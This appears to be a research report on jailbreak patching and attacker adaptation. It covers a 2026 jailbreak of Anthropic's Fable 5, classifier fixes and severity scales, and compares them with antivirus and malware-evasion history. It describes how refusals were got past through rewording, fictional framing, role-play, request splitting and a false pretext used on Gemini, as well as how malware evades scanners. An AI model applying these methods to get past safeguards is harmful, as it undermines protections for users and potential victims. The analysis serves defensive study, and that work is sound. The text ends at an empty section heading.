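Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says they got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The software blogger Willison, in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, quotes the company's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. A script Willison was running lost access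 to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the technique the Amazon researchers had used. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Hall (2026) gives a different cause for the shutdown in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, written for 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks. Hall attributes it to a viral jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for a large public collection of jailbreaks. But Hall wrote on 16 June, two weeks before Anthropic published its account. According to CNAS, the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner", which sounds much more like Amazon than Pliny. CNAS adds that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model.

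Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her. She thought the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that no developer could block such requests without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic has an interest in playing the jailbreak down. CNAS still considered the jailbreak's severity contested on 26 June.

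From Moussouris's description, the technique looks like a variant rather than a new family. Fable 5 refused one request, so the researchers rephrased it as routine repair work and did several more steps by hand. Rewording was enough to get this far even on a new model with unusually strict safeguards.

### What the patch did

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the responses in the remaining cases contain too little detail to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

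A block rate of 99 per cent is less secure than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which passes one half at 69 attempts. However, dozens of blocked requests are also conspicuous. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days' storage of all traffic, partly so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests.

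The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the report, not to reworded versions, which forum users and criminal sellers tend to try first. The patch's new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This would be expected from Moussouris's argument, since a request to repair code looks much the same whoever sends it.

The fix came 18 days after the export controls, longer than the 1 to 10 days Anthropic had expected in 2025 for most classifier updates. But those 18 days included negotiations and government testing, so they don't show how quickly Anthropic could have shipped the classifier by itself. The shutdown also makes any comparison of attacks before and after the patch unreliable. The public had Fable 5 for a little over three days, and then nobody outside Anthropic and its testers could attack it for more than two weeks. A burst of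 new jailbreaks in July could have been a response to the patch or what people would have found in June if the model had stayed online.

### Why a wide safety margin changes the count

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits uses such as writing ransomware. It also intends to block high-risk requests, such as writing exploits, until it has better ways to restrict them to people it trusts, even though security professionals have good reasons to make such requests. It allows many low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them. It tries to allow benign requests, such as debugging.

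Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these the safety margin. Any classifier makes mistakes near the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks. If Anthropic put that boundary exactly where harm begins, every request that slipped past would be harmful, but most are harmless because it sets the boundary well inside the range of harmless requests. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

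It then distinguishes jailbreaks by how far past the boundary they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request in the safety margin, or occasionally to an ambiguous one, but to nothing clearly harmful.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

On 30 June Anthropic judged every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor. The label depends on harm, not on how widely a technique works, so a jailbreak that unblocked everything in the margin but nothing beyond it would still be minor.

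This makes a simple count of new jailbreaks misleading. For example, a classifier might block 20 kinds of harmful request and 10 kinds of harmless one. Attackers can't get any of the harmful requests through, but they find two jailbreaks by bypassing the block on one in five of the harmless kinds. The developer then widens the margin to 50 kinds of harmless request. With the same skill and success rate, attackers now have 10 jailbreaks, but they still can't get any harmful requests through.

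The same problem affects the number of families. Some of those 10 bypasses might work for reasons nobody had exploited before, so attacks could become more varied by this report's definition while the harm they can do stays at zero. A developer deciding how often to patch would need a separate count of the families that reach harmful behaviour.

A wide margin also gives more people a reason to look for bypasses. SC Media collected complaints from security researchers in the first days after launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM found that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Some programmers will presumably reword their requests until one works. They mean no harm, but under Anthropic's categories their successes are minor jailbreaks.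 The June patch blocked more coding requests, which gave these programmers more reason to try.

Minor jailbreaks may still help someone with worse intentions. A person who finds out how to get a harmless request past the classifier learns something about how it works, and may be able to extend the technique. But the technique may work only because the request is nearly acceptable, in which case it will fail on anything clearly harmful. Anthropic's figures don't show how often a minor jailbreak grows into a serious one, so we can't tell from them whether a wide margin wastes attackers' time or helps them learn.

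### How many old jailbreaks still worked

0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and runs it against each new model. Hall reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The number fell by 30 per cent from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, then by 88 per cent from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

The last figure is the least certain because the shutdown cut the testing short. If Fable 5 were exactly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, testers would have found 11 working jailbreaks after trying about an eighth of the catalogue. Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue is or how much of it 0DIN tried, but does write that the company ran its tests before access ended, so 0DIN probably tried much more than an eighth.

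Testers who didn't check which model had replied could also have recorded answers from Opus 4.8 as successful jailbreaks of Fable 5, which would make 11 too high. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, and 91 of the catalogued jailbreaks work on Opus 4.8.

An outside partner of Anthropic tested Fable 5 on cybersecurity and found that it complied with no harmful requests. The partner sent single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. This result is compatible with 0DIN's count if the 11 jailbreaks worked on subjects that the new classifiers don't cover. Both organisations keep their raw results private, so outsiders have only the totals. 0DIN also sells a scanner for this kind of test, so it has a reason to stress that some old jailbreaks always survive, though its figures are quite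 favourable to Anthropic.

0DIN's test, like the fortnightly retests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in early 2024, measures how many old attacks still work, not how many new ones appear. A model could block the whole catalogue in its first week and be vulnerable to 50 new attacks in its second. The counts also don't group attacks by family. The 80 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 but not on Fable 5 might all be variants of a single role-play or come from a dozen families.

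The counts are still useful as a measure of the pressure to invent new attacks. Someone starting on Opus 4.8 had about eight times as many ready-made jailbreaks as someone starting on Fable 5. If losing old attacks makes people invent new ones, Fable 5's users had more reason to do so than anyone before them. But they also had an easy alternative, because Anthropic passed their blocked requests to Opus 4.8. That model was good enough for the criminal seller Trim, whose tool was using it to attack websites that same month.

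### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The time experts need is a better measure of how hard it is to find a new attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had spent two years looking for universal jailbreaks, broke every system it tried. One model took about 10 minutes, using a public attack the team already knew. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

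These times vary widely by subject. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers to forbidden biology questions and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the differences to how much work each company puts into protecting a given subject, because more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. People can post jailbreaks of a new model within hours of a developer reporting excellent test results because they are usually asking about subjects that the developer has protected less.

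Davies called hours of work a rough metric. One difficulty is that Davies's team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. If a defence becomes ten times harder to beat and the attackers' tools become ten times faster, the hours stay the same even though both sides have invented a great deal.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. In February the institute developed a stronger automated way to find jailbreaks, which CNAS believes began a period in which they are easier to find. In April it found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to CNAS's summary of Anthropic's documents, the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days had broadened it to cover longer tasks that the model carries out in many steps.

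This is fairly strong evidence that better defences force attackers to invent new attacks. The team used a known attack when one worked, and built new systems as defences improved. But its members are paid to break safeguards, so they can't give up or take the request to a weaker model, as most attackers can. A more sophisticated attack may also combine or automate familiar techniques without adding a new family of attacks, and Davies gives no breakdown by technique.

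Anthropic describes the institute's work on Fable 5 more cautiously than CNAS does. At launch, Anthropic said the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, while an outside bounty programme had found none in over 1,000 hours. On 30 June it said nobody had found one. The accounts may differ because they define the term differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic and its partners were still trying to agree on a standard definition of "universal jailbreak".

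### Grading jailbreaks and keeping them quiet

When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. It also published the draft severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational only, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores decide the initial level:

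| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers abilities that existing tools and other models don't |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. For any other jailbreak, Anthropic can raise the initial level, for instance if the jailbreak will take a long time to patch, but can't lower it.

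If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably have been rated CJS-0, since every other model tested could write the same exploit code. It still led to export controls, a worldwide shutdown and a new classifier. As with Microsoft Designer, the speed of the response seems to have depended more on outside pressure than on the danger of the technique. But Anthropic drafted the scale just after this dispute and benefits from one that would have rated the incident as trivial. CNAS proposed four criteria of its own. Like Anthropic's draft, they consider how dangerous the answers are and whether they are already available. Unlike the draft, they also consider whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task.

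A published technique gets the maximum discoverability score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. Anthropic proposes to set its response by the overall level, so publishing a jailbreak may bring a faster patch. This is sensible for protecting users, but it gives people who want their jailbreak to last another reason to hide it. Harmless bypasses score low even when published, so they are safer to post, and the public record may fill up with them.

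Pliny's claims are hard to judge because the attacks remain partly or wholly private. The June claim has some public evidence. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes posts and screenshots on cybersecurity and chemistry topics, but considers the evidence disputed. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak because Pliny had not got past the separate classifiers. Both could be partly right, because Pliny may have got the model to answer questions that it was trained to refuse but that the classifiers had no reason to block.

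VPN Central's list of Pliny's alleged methods includes storytelling, disguised characters and splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, which are all old families of attack. The unusual element was coordinating several AI agents, which might count as a new family or just as a faster way to apply the old ones.

In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak technique but withheld it. Someone protecting a valuable jailbreak from patches would do this, but so would someone who had no such jailbreak and wanted attention. If the technique is real, it would be the best candidate for an attack invented in response to Fable 5's safeguards, but it can't count as evidence until somebody else tries it.

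### Looser safeguards by the autumn

After July, Anthropic mostly loosened Fable's safeguards. It described the changes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), *Made with Fable 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with the new cybersecurity classifier | More blocks during ordinary coding |
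| 7 August | Anthropic retrains the biology classifier on more detailed rules | About 85 per cent fewer biology requests go to a less capable model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks per coding session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 instead |

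The September change reversed part of the June patch. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak had mostly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Two months after the model's return, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 do this for anyone, though it still sent requests for exploits to its less capable Opus models. Because people no longer needed a jailbreak to identify vulnerabilities, the change should have reduced the number of minor jailbreaks even if attackers' skill stayed the same. Anyone comparing monthly counts of Fable jailbreaks would have to allow for this.

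Customers' complaints seem to have been a large part of the reason. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes users' requests to different AI models. Perla's customers wanted to depend less on Claude, in part because of the blocks. This is also displacement, but of paying customers with legitimate work. A developer that responds to every minor jailbreak by blocking more requests may lose these customers before it discourages any attackers, which limits how far it can widen the margin.

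Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Two outside organisations had tested the new safeguards, and the company Gray Swan had run automated attacks. If "critical" means the same as in the draft scale, there could still be jailbreaks up to CJS-3, which Anthropic would call high severity. The announcement doesn't include the number of jailbreaks submitted through HackerOne or sort them by technique, so it can't show whether attacks on Fable became more varied after June.

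By November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the two models as identical apart from Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The vetting programme for Mythos lets legitimate researchers work without bypassing safeguards. It might also attract criminals, who were already trying to buy accounts with fewer restrictions on other models. They could find it easier to pass the vetting or buy a vetted account than to find a new jailbreak.

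### A fix that may not have lasted

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, covers a complaint by a security researcher about two older fixes. In July the researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT team had described seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market listing, the researcher tried one of the two again, a jailbreak called Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also complained that Anthropic had not answered emails about it.

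There is good public evidence that Inception was well known. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) described it as fictional framing that affected several companies' chatbots. The claim that it still worked on Claude in late 2026 depends on the researcher's own test. In the original work, it produced answers about petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment, so the complaint is not evidence against the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic built in June.

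If the researcher is right, Anthropic may never have fully fixed the jailbreak, or a later model may have reintroduced the weakness. This can happen in retraining because a new model doesn't necessarily keep every refusal its predecessor learned. People who retry old prompts after each release would then sometimes succeed without inventing anything. Because these successes would come soon after an update, anyone who dated attacks by when they were reported could mistake a trick from April 2025 for a new response to the latest safeguards.

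## Antivirus updates and self-changing malware

Developers have been patching jailbreaks for only about four years, but antivirus companies have been sending out updates since the late 1980s. Malware writers, like jailbreakers, want their tricks to keep working after defenders have seen them. The history of antivirus software therefore shows what attackers do when updates continue for decades.

A virus is a kind of malware, or malicious software, that spreads by copying itself into other programs. By November 1996, people had written more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then a common operating system for PCs, according to *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997). Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, thought viruses had become more complex at least partly because antivirus products had improved.

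### From fixed signatures to code that rewrites itself

The first viruses made exact copies of themselves. An antivirus researcher who received a sample looked for a signature, a sequence of bytes found in every copy of the virus and not in other programs. The researcher's company added the signature to its scanner, which searched customers' files for it. Sending out a new signature is the closest thing in this field to patching a single jailbreak.

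Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus scrambles most of its code with a different key in each copy, so the scrambled part differs from copy to copy. But a computer can't run scrambled code, so every copy needs a short program, called a decryptor, to unscramble the rest. The decryptor was the same in every copy, so antivirus companies wrote signatures for it instead. This usually worked, although these shorter signatures were more likely to match harmless programs by accident.

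In 1990 an American programmer, Mark Washburn, wrote a virus that also varied its decryptor. It became known as 1260, after its length in bytes, and is generally considered the first polymorphic virus. By most accounts Washburn wanted to show antivirus companies that searching for fixed bytes was not enough. Soon afterwards a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a module that others could attach to their viruses to make them polymorphic. Like Storm-2139's software, it let many people use what one person had invented.

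Engines like this are hard to write because their decryptors must look unrelated but all work, and a random change to a program usually breaks it. According to Nachenberg, virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine, and the most complex could generate "billions of billions of billions" of decryptors. No list of signatures could cover them all. At first, antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each engine. These programs took a lot of skilled work to write and often slowed the scanner down.

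Around 1995, several companies adopted a more general solution. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything else, so the scanner can then search the decrypted code for an ordinary signature. Nachenberg reports that this cut the time to update a scanner for a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours.

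The scanner still needs a rule for when to stop the simulation. Simulating every file for five minutes would catch nearly everything, but customers won't put up with the delay. A virus can exploit this by starting with instructions that do nothing, so the scanner stops before the decryption begins. It can also use instructions that the simulated processor handles incorrectly. Nachenberg warned that viruses able to resist simulation might be no harder to write than the ones already in circulation.

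Virus writers also developed metamorphic viruses, which rewrite all of their code in each copy instead of hiding a fixed program under changing encryption. This leaves antivirus software no constant sequence of bytes to find, even after the virus has started running. Metamorphic viruses take a lot of work to write. In Simile, one from 2002, about 90 per cent of the code did the rewriting.

| Type of virus | What differs between copies | What stays the same | How a scanner can find it |
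|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Nothing | The whole virus | Search for a signature |
| Encrypted | The scrambled code | The decryptor | Search for the decryptor |
| Polymorphic | The scrambled code and the decryptor | The code after decryption | Simulate the program, then search |
| Metamorphic | All the code | What the code does | Analyse its structure or behaviour |

### Routine updates and new methods of detection

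Encryption, polymorphism and metamorphism defeat scanners for different reasons, so they count as separate families of evasion under this report's definitions. These three new families appeared over roughly 15 years, during which people wrote many thousands of viruses. Each family undermined a whole method of scanning, whereas a virus writer could get past a single new signature just by changing the bytes it matched.

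This suggests that routine antivirus updates lead attackers to produce variants of existing malware, while a new detection method gives them a reason to develop a new family. If jailbreaks work the same way, training an existing classifier on last month's prompts should mostly lead attackers to reword their prompts, while introducing classifiers for the first time should lead them to invent more new methods. A developer could then update its classifiers much more often without making attacks more varied.

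The history is only weak evidence that antivirus updates led to self-changing malware, because the order of events doesn't show what caused them, and Nachenberg gives very few dates. Cascade, an encrypted virus, was already spreading in the late 1980s, when few computers had antivirus software, so its author was not responding to years of effective scanning. If Washburn did write 1260 as a demonstration, he was anticipating where scanners would fail rather than replacing a virus that scanners had started to catch. Antivirus companies then took about five years to adopt a general defence against polymorphism, so the pace of invention did not depend on rapid updates from both sides.

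New technology also led to new viruses, regardless of what scanners did. Nachenberg's 1997 article mentions a then-recent type that spread through macros, small programs embedded in documents, which gave virus writers a new place to put a virus. His later talk, *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, attributed much of the evolution of viruses to the arrival of popular new computing platforms and to progress in antivirus technology. The role of new platforms fits the fourth hypothesis, that invention follows new products instead of patches.

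### Repacking on the attacker's server

A virus that rewrites itself has to carry its rewriting engine with it, so anyone who catches a copy can study the engine. Criminals can avoid this by rewriting the malware on their own computers before they send it out. They use a packer, a tool that compresses or scrambles a finished program and adds code to restore it when it runs. Repacking changes how the file looks but not what it does. Other criminals sell packers, so malware writers don't need to make their own.

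Caballero, Grier and colleagues recorded how often this happened in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*. Pay-per-install services charge customers to put their malware on other people's computers. The price was $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the most popular countries and $7 or $8 in the least popular. From August 2010 to February 2011, the researchers ran programs that imitated the services' download software. They collected more than a million downloads from four services and found 9,153 distinct files among them.

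They sorted the August downloads into 57 malware families by the network traffic each program produced. Antivirus researchers use "family" for programs that share code or behaviour, so a malware family is more like a product line than a family of evasion. On average, distributors repacked a family at least once every 11 days. The ten most downloaded families, leaving out kits sold to many different criminals, averaged 6.5 days. These are some of the ten:

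| Malware family | Main purpose | Distinct files in August 2010 | Average days between new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitysuite | Fake antivirus software | 100 | 0.4 |
| Hiloti | Installing other malware | 43 | 0.8 |
| Rustock | Sending spam | 15 | 2.1 |
| Gleishug | Faking clicks on adverts | 15 | 3.6 |
| Nuseek | Faking clicks on adverts | 2 | 14.1 |

The 6.5-day average is a little misleading because it includes a family for which the researchers saw only one file, available for 28 days, and so never observed a repacking. The median for the ten families is about three days.

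One service, Zlob, created a new file for every request. When researchers requested the same program 27 times in a row, they received 27 different working files, all the same size. A signature that matches only one of those files won't protect anyone who receives a different one.

Caballero and colleagues interpret the repacking rate as a sign of how worried distributors were about antivirus signatures. That is probably right, since repacking has little other use for them. But the study did not compare the dates of new files with the dates of antivirus updates, so it can't show whether distributors repacked because scanners had detected their files or because they followed a schedule. Zlob's distributors, at least, could not have been waiting for updates, because they produced a new file for every request.

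The programs' behaviour changed much more slowly than their files. The researchers' descriptions of August's network traffic matched 92 per cent of downloads that month and, without revision, 86 per cent in September and 77 per cent in October. Some of that decline would have come from new customers bringing different malware, so existing families probably changed their behaviour even less than these figures imply.

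### Testing malware before release

Repacking is more useful to criminals if they can check that it worked. Free websites scan a file with many antivirus products at once, but they often pass the file to the antivirus companies, which can then write a signature for it. Caballero and colleagues found that pay-per-install services told people not to use these sites.

Scan4You offered the same kind of test without sharing the files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, the service operated from at least 2009 and had at least thousands of users at its height. One customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from U.S. shops. The developer of Citadel, a toolkit for making malware that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4You into the toolkit so that its users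 could test files without visiting Scan4You's website.

Testing like this removes much of the benefit of faster updates. Suppose an antivirus company needs 24 hours to obtain a new file, write a signature and deliver it. If an attacker uses each file for a week, customers are protected for six days out of seven, but if the attacker repacks every day, each signature arrives just as the file goes out of use. Cutting the delay to 12 hours would protect customers half the time, but only until the attacker repacked twice a day, as Securitysuite's distributors did. The faster updates would then have doubled the number of variants without improving protection or leading to a new malware family.

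An attacker who can't test files against scanners will release some repacked files that match an existing signature and fail at once, and won't know when a working file has stopped working. An attacker with a service like Scan4You can release only the files that pass, and replace each one as soon as a scanner detects it. Faster updates help against people who don't repack, and make a little more work for those who do. But repacking is so easy that the extra work is unlikely to deter many attackers.

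Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* describes a weakness in Scan4You's secrecy. The service stopped antivirus products from reporting the files it scanned, but it also checked whether the products would block particular web addresses. Trend Micro, an antivirus company, kept its list of bad addresses on its own servers, so it could see each of these checks. Criminals usually checked an address just before starting a campaign, and in many cases Trend Micro could block the address before they used it.

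Scan4You went offline in May 2017 after its two main operators were arrested. Trend Micro expected customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major competitor still online, but saw no significant growth in address checks there. It concluded that most customers had stopped using public testing services. This is one of the few cases with evidence that attackers who lost a tool didn't just switch to the nearest substitute. However, Trend Micro could see only address checks, so it would have missed customers who tested files elsewhere or bought their own copies of the antivirus products.

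The business of hiding malware from antivirus software survived into 2025. In May of that year, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four web domains used to sell antivirus testing and tools for disguising malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. Investigators linked the sites to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment.

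### Exploit kits and the dates of signatures

In *Kizzle*, Stock, Livshits and Zorn studied exploit kits, a type of malware whose outer layer changed every few days while its inner code hardly changed. An exploit kit is a ready-made package that criminals put on a web page to attack visitors through known flaws in their browsers. The outer layer, called a packer, contains code that checks which software the visitor has and code that exploits the flaws. In 2014 the researchers followed four of the most common kits, Nuclear, Angler, RIG and Sweet Orange.

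From June to August, Nuclear's packer changed 13 times. Only one change affected how it worked, and the other 12 were superficial, such as splitting up a suspicious word with different filler characters. The inner code changed twice. In late July the kit gained a check for antivirus software on the visitor's computer, which its author had apparently copied from RIG, and in late August it gained an attack on a flaw known since 2013. So Nuclear's author kept changing the kit but borrowed most of the new material.

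The check for antivirus software is a form of displacement. If a kit found certain antivirus products, it stopped the attack to avoid detection. Three of the four kits used identical code to do this. Visitors with those products were safer, but the criminals could still attack those without them.

Two episodes from August 2014 can be compared with the dates of signatures from one widely used antivirus product. In one, the product had been recognising Angler by a distinctive piece of text. On 13 August Angler's author moved that text into the scrambled part of the kit, and the product missed many copies until it got a new signature on about 19 August. The change hid exactly the text that the old signature matched, so it was very likely a response to that signature. But Stock and colleagues don't say when the company had released the old signature, so we don't know how long Angler's author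 took to respond.

Nuclear's filler characters changed on 17, 19 and 22 August. The product's first new signature that seemed to address these changes appeared on 25 August, and Nuclear changed again on the 26th. Nuclear's author had already made three changes in under a week without any new signature from this product, so the last change, though it looks like a response to the signature, would probably have come at about that time anyway. Other products may have released signatures on those days, and Stock and colleagues note that the old signature may still have been working. With a single product and no comparison group, neither episode can show whether faster signatures would have led to faster changes.

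The Kizzle system takes advantage of the stable inner code. It groups similar web pages, unpacks one page from each group and compares the result with known kits. If the result matches one, Kizzle writes a new signature for the outer layer. With 50 machines, it processed a day's data in about 90 minutes. In August 2014, the antivirus product missed 13 per cent of the 58,856 pages containing one of the four kits, while Kizzle missed 0.6 per cent.

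Nobody was trying to evade Kizzle during these tests, a limitation shared by the weekly detector that Piet and colleagues tested on jailbreaks. Stock and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around Kizzle's signatures by trial and error, although Kizzle might recognise the inner code again the next day. An attacker who found an easy way to rewrite the inner code would be much harder to detect.

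### Millions of files, far fewer kinds

Cisco Talos (2025), the security research group of the networking company Cisco, says its antivirus operation finds 85,000 malicious files a day, or about 31 million a year. Counts of new malware files like this one overstate how inventive attackers are, because the files are not all separate inventions.

But a server like Zlob's could produce all 85,000 by sending one program to 85,000 computers. In Caballero and colleagues' August data, the 20 most common families accounted for 495 distinct files, a fifth of which were Securitysuite. Counting kinds of evasion instead of malware families would reduce the measured variety further, because many of the 57 families could have used the same kind of packer.

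Malware families are much harder to count than files, because a computer can tell whether two files are identical, but someone has to decide whether two different files belong together. Caballero and colleagues could match only 35 of their 57 families to names in general use, partly because antivirus companies often had different names for the same family. Their method also covered most downloads but only 36 per cent of the distinct files. When they examined 243 of the files that produced no network traffic, they found broken programs that wouldn't run. A daily total of new files may therefore include some that could never have done any harm.

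Counts of jailbreak prompts have the same problem, as with Franco's hundreds of thousands of attempts from only four families.

### Malware that asks an AI model to rewrite it

In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found a program, which Google named PROMPTFLUX, that was designed to change its own code by prompting Google's Gemini model for new ways to hide from antivirus software. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour, which would make it metamorphic without its author having to build an elaborate engine like Simile's.

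PROMPTFLUX was not ready for use. Its author had switched off the function that replaced the old code with the new, and Google found that the program couldn't compromise a victim's computer. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, then used what it learned to make Gemini and its classifiers better at refusing such requests.

Malware like this will probably stay rare. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that the AI company can revoke the API key once it notices the misuse, which disables that function in every copy using the key. The results are also unpredictable, so if 100 infected computers request the same code from a model, some will get code that doesn't work. Nachenberg's mutation engines took weeks to write because every new version had to work, and a language model can't guarantee that. Running the model on the victim's computer would avoid the need for a key, but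 a download of 10 gigabytes or more is easy to notice.

PROMPTFLUX also kept some parts constant. The hourly version prompted Gemini to preserve the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite, because the rewriting would stop without them. A scanner could in principle search for those parts, much as early scanners searched for the fixed decryptor in an encrypted virus.

The argument about revoked keys has become weaker since then. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which uses DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini to choose its next action and can keep operating if one of them becomes unavailable. Malware that rewrites itself could have the same backup. A research worm used an open model on a single graphics processor to adapt its attacks as it spread (Harper, 2026, *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own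 Attacks To Infect Computers*), and nobody can revoke access to a model that an attacker runs privately. Cisco Talos has released a free tool for finding malware that uses AI (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*).

These programs still seem to be a tiny part of the total. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) analysed over 400 samples that involved AI in some way, including some that only imitated an AI brand. That wasn't a complete count, but it is very small compared with 85,000 new files a day.

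Attackers can get most of the benefit of AI without putting it inside the malware. They can use a model to write or disguise a program on their own computers, check that it works, test it against antivirus products and then release it. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers as moving towards industrial-scale use of generative models. This use would be hard to see in the finished malware, so the small number of samples with AI inside them is weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers produce variants.

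### Testing a jailbreak in front of the developer

Antivirus companies did best when they looked for something attackers could not easily change. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself to do any harm, so a scanner can wait for it to do so. A classifier that reads the model's answers works a little like this, because a jailbreak is only useful if it produces a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues' second system also judged suspected jailbreaks by their effect, and it kept its performance for ten months without retraining. But a harmful answer can take countless forms, whereas a virus decrypts to the same code every time. An attacker may also be able to get the model to encode its answer so that the classifier can't read it.

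The biggest difference is that malware writers can test their work in private. They can buy an antivirus product, install it on an offline computer and try a thousand files without the company finding out. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer receives every attempt, including the failures. Jailbreakers using Claude or Gemini are therefore in much the same position as Scan4You's customers when they checked web addresses.

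Google's 2025 report shows how useful this can be. A user linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The user then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful answers, and reused the pretext for other tasks. Google could see the refusal, the pretext and the later requests in order, and it shut down the user's accounts and strengthened its safeguards. If the user had been testing a malware file on a private scanner, Google would have seen only the version that worked, and only after someone had used it. The false pretext was also a familiar tactic, since it is a kind of role-play.

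A developer still has to recognise which attempts come from the same attacker. Someone with several stolen keys can spread failures across different customers' accounts, and each may look like an ordinary refused request. Attackers can also practise in private on an open-weight model, which is the nearest equivalent to buying an antivirus scanner. But the hosted model has different training and usually has classifiers that the open one lacks. A jailbreak that works in private may therefore fail on the hosted model, and the developer will have a record of the attempt.

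## Spam filters and the changing forms of spam

Email providers, like developers of hosted AI models, receive failed attempts as well as successful ones, because all spam sent to their users passes through their servers. Researchers also have archives of spam going back to 1998 and can run old filters on them to check whether a trick disappears once filters catch it. This is much harder to do with jailbreaks.

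### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

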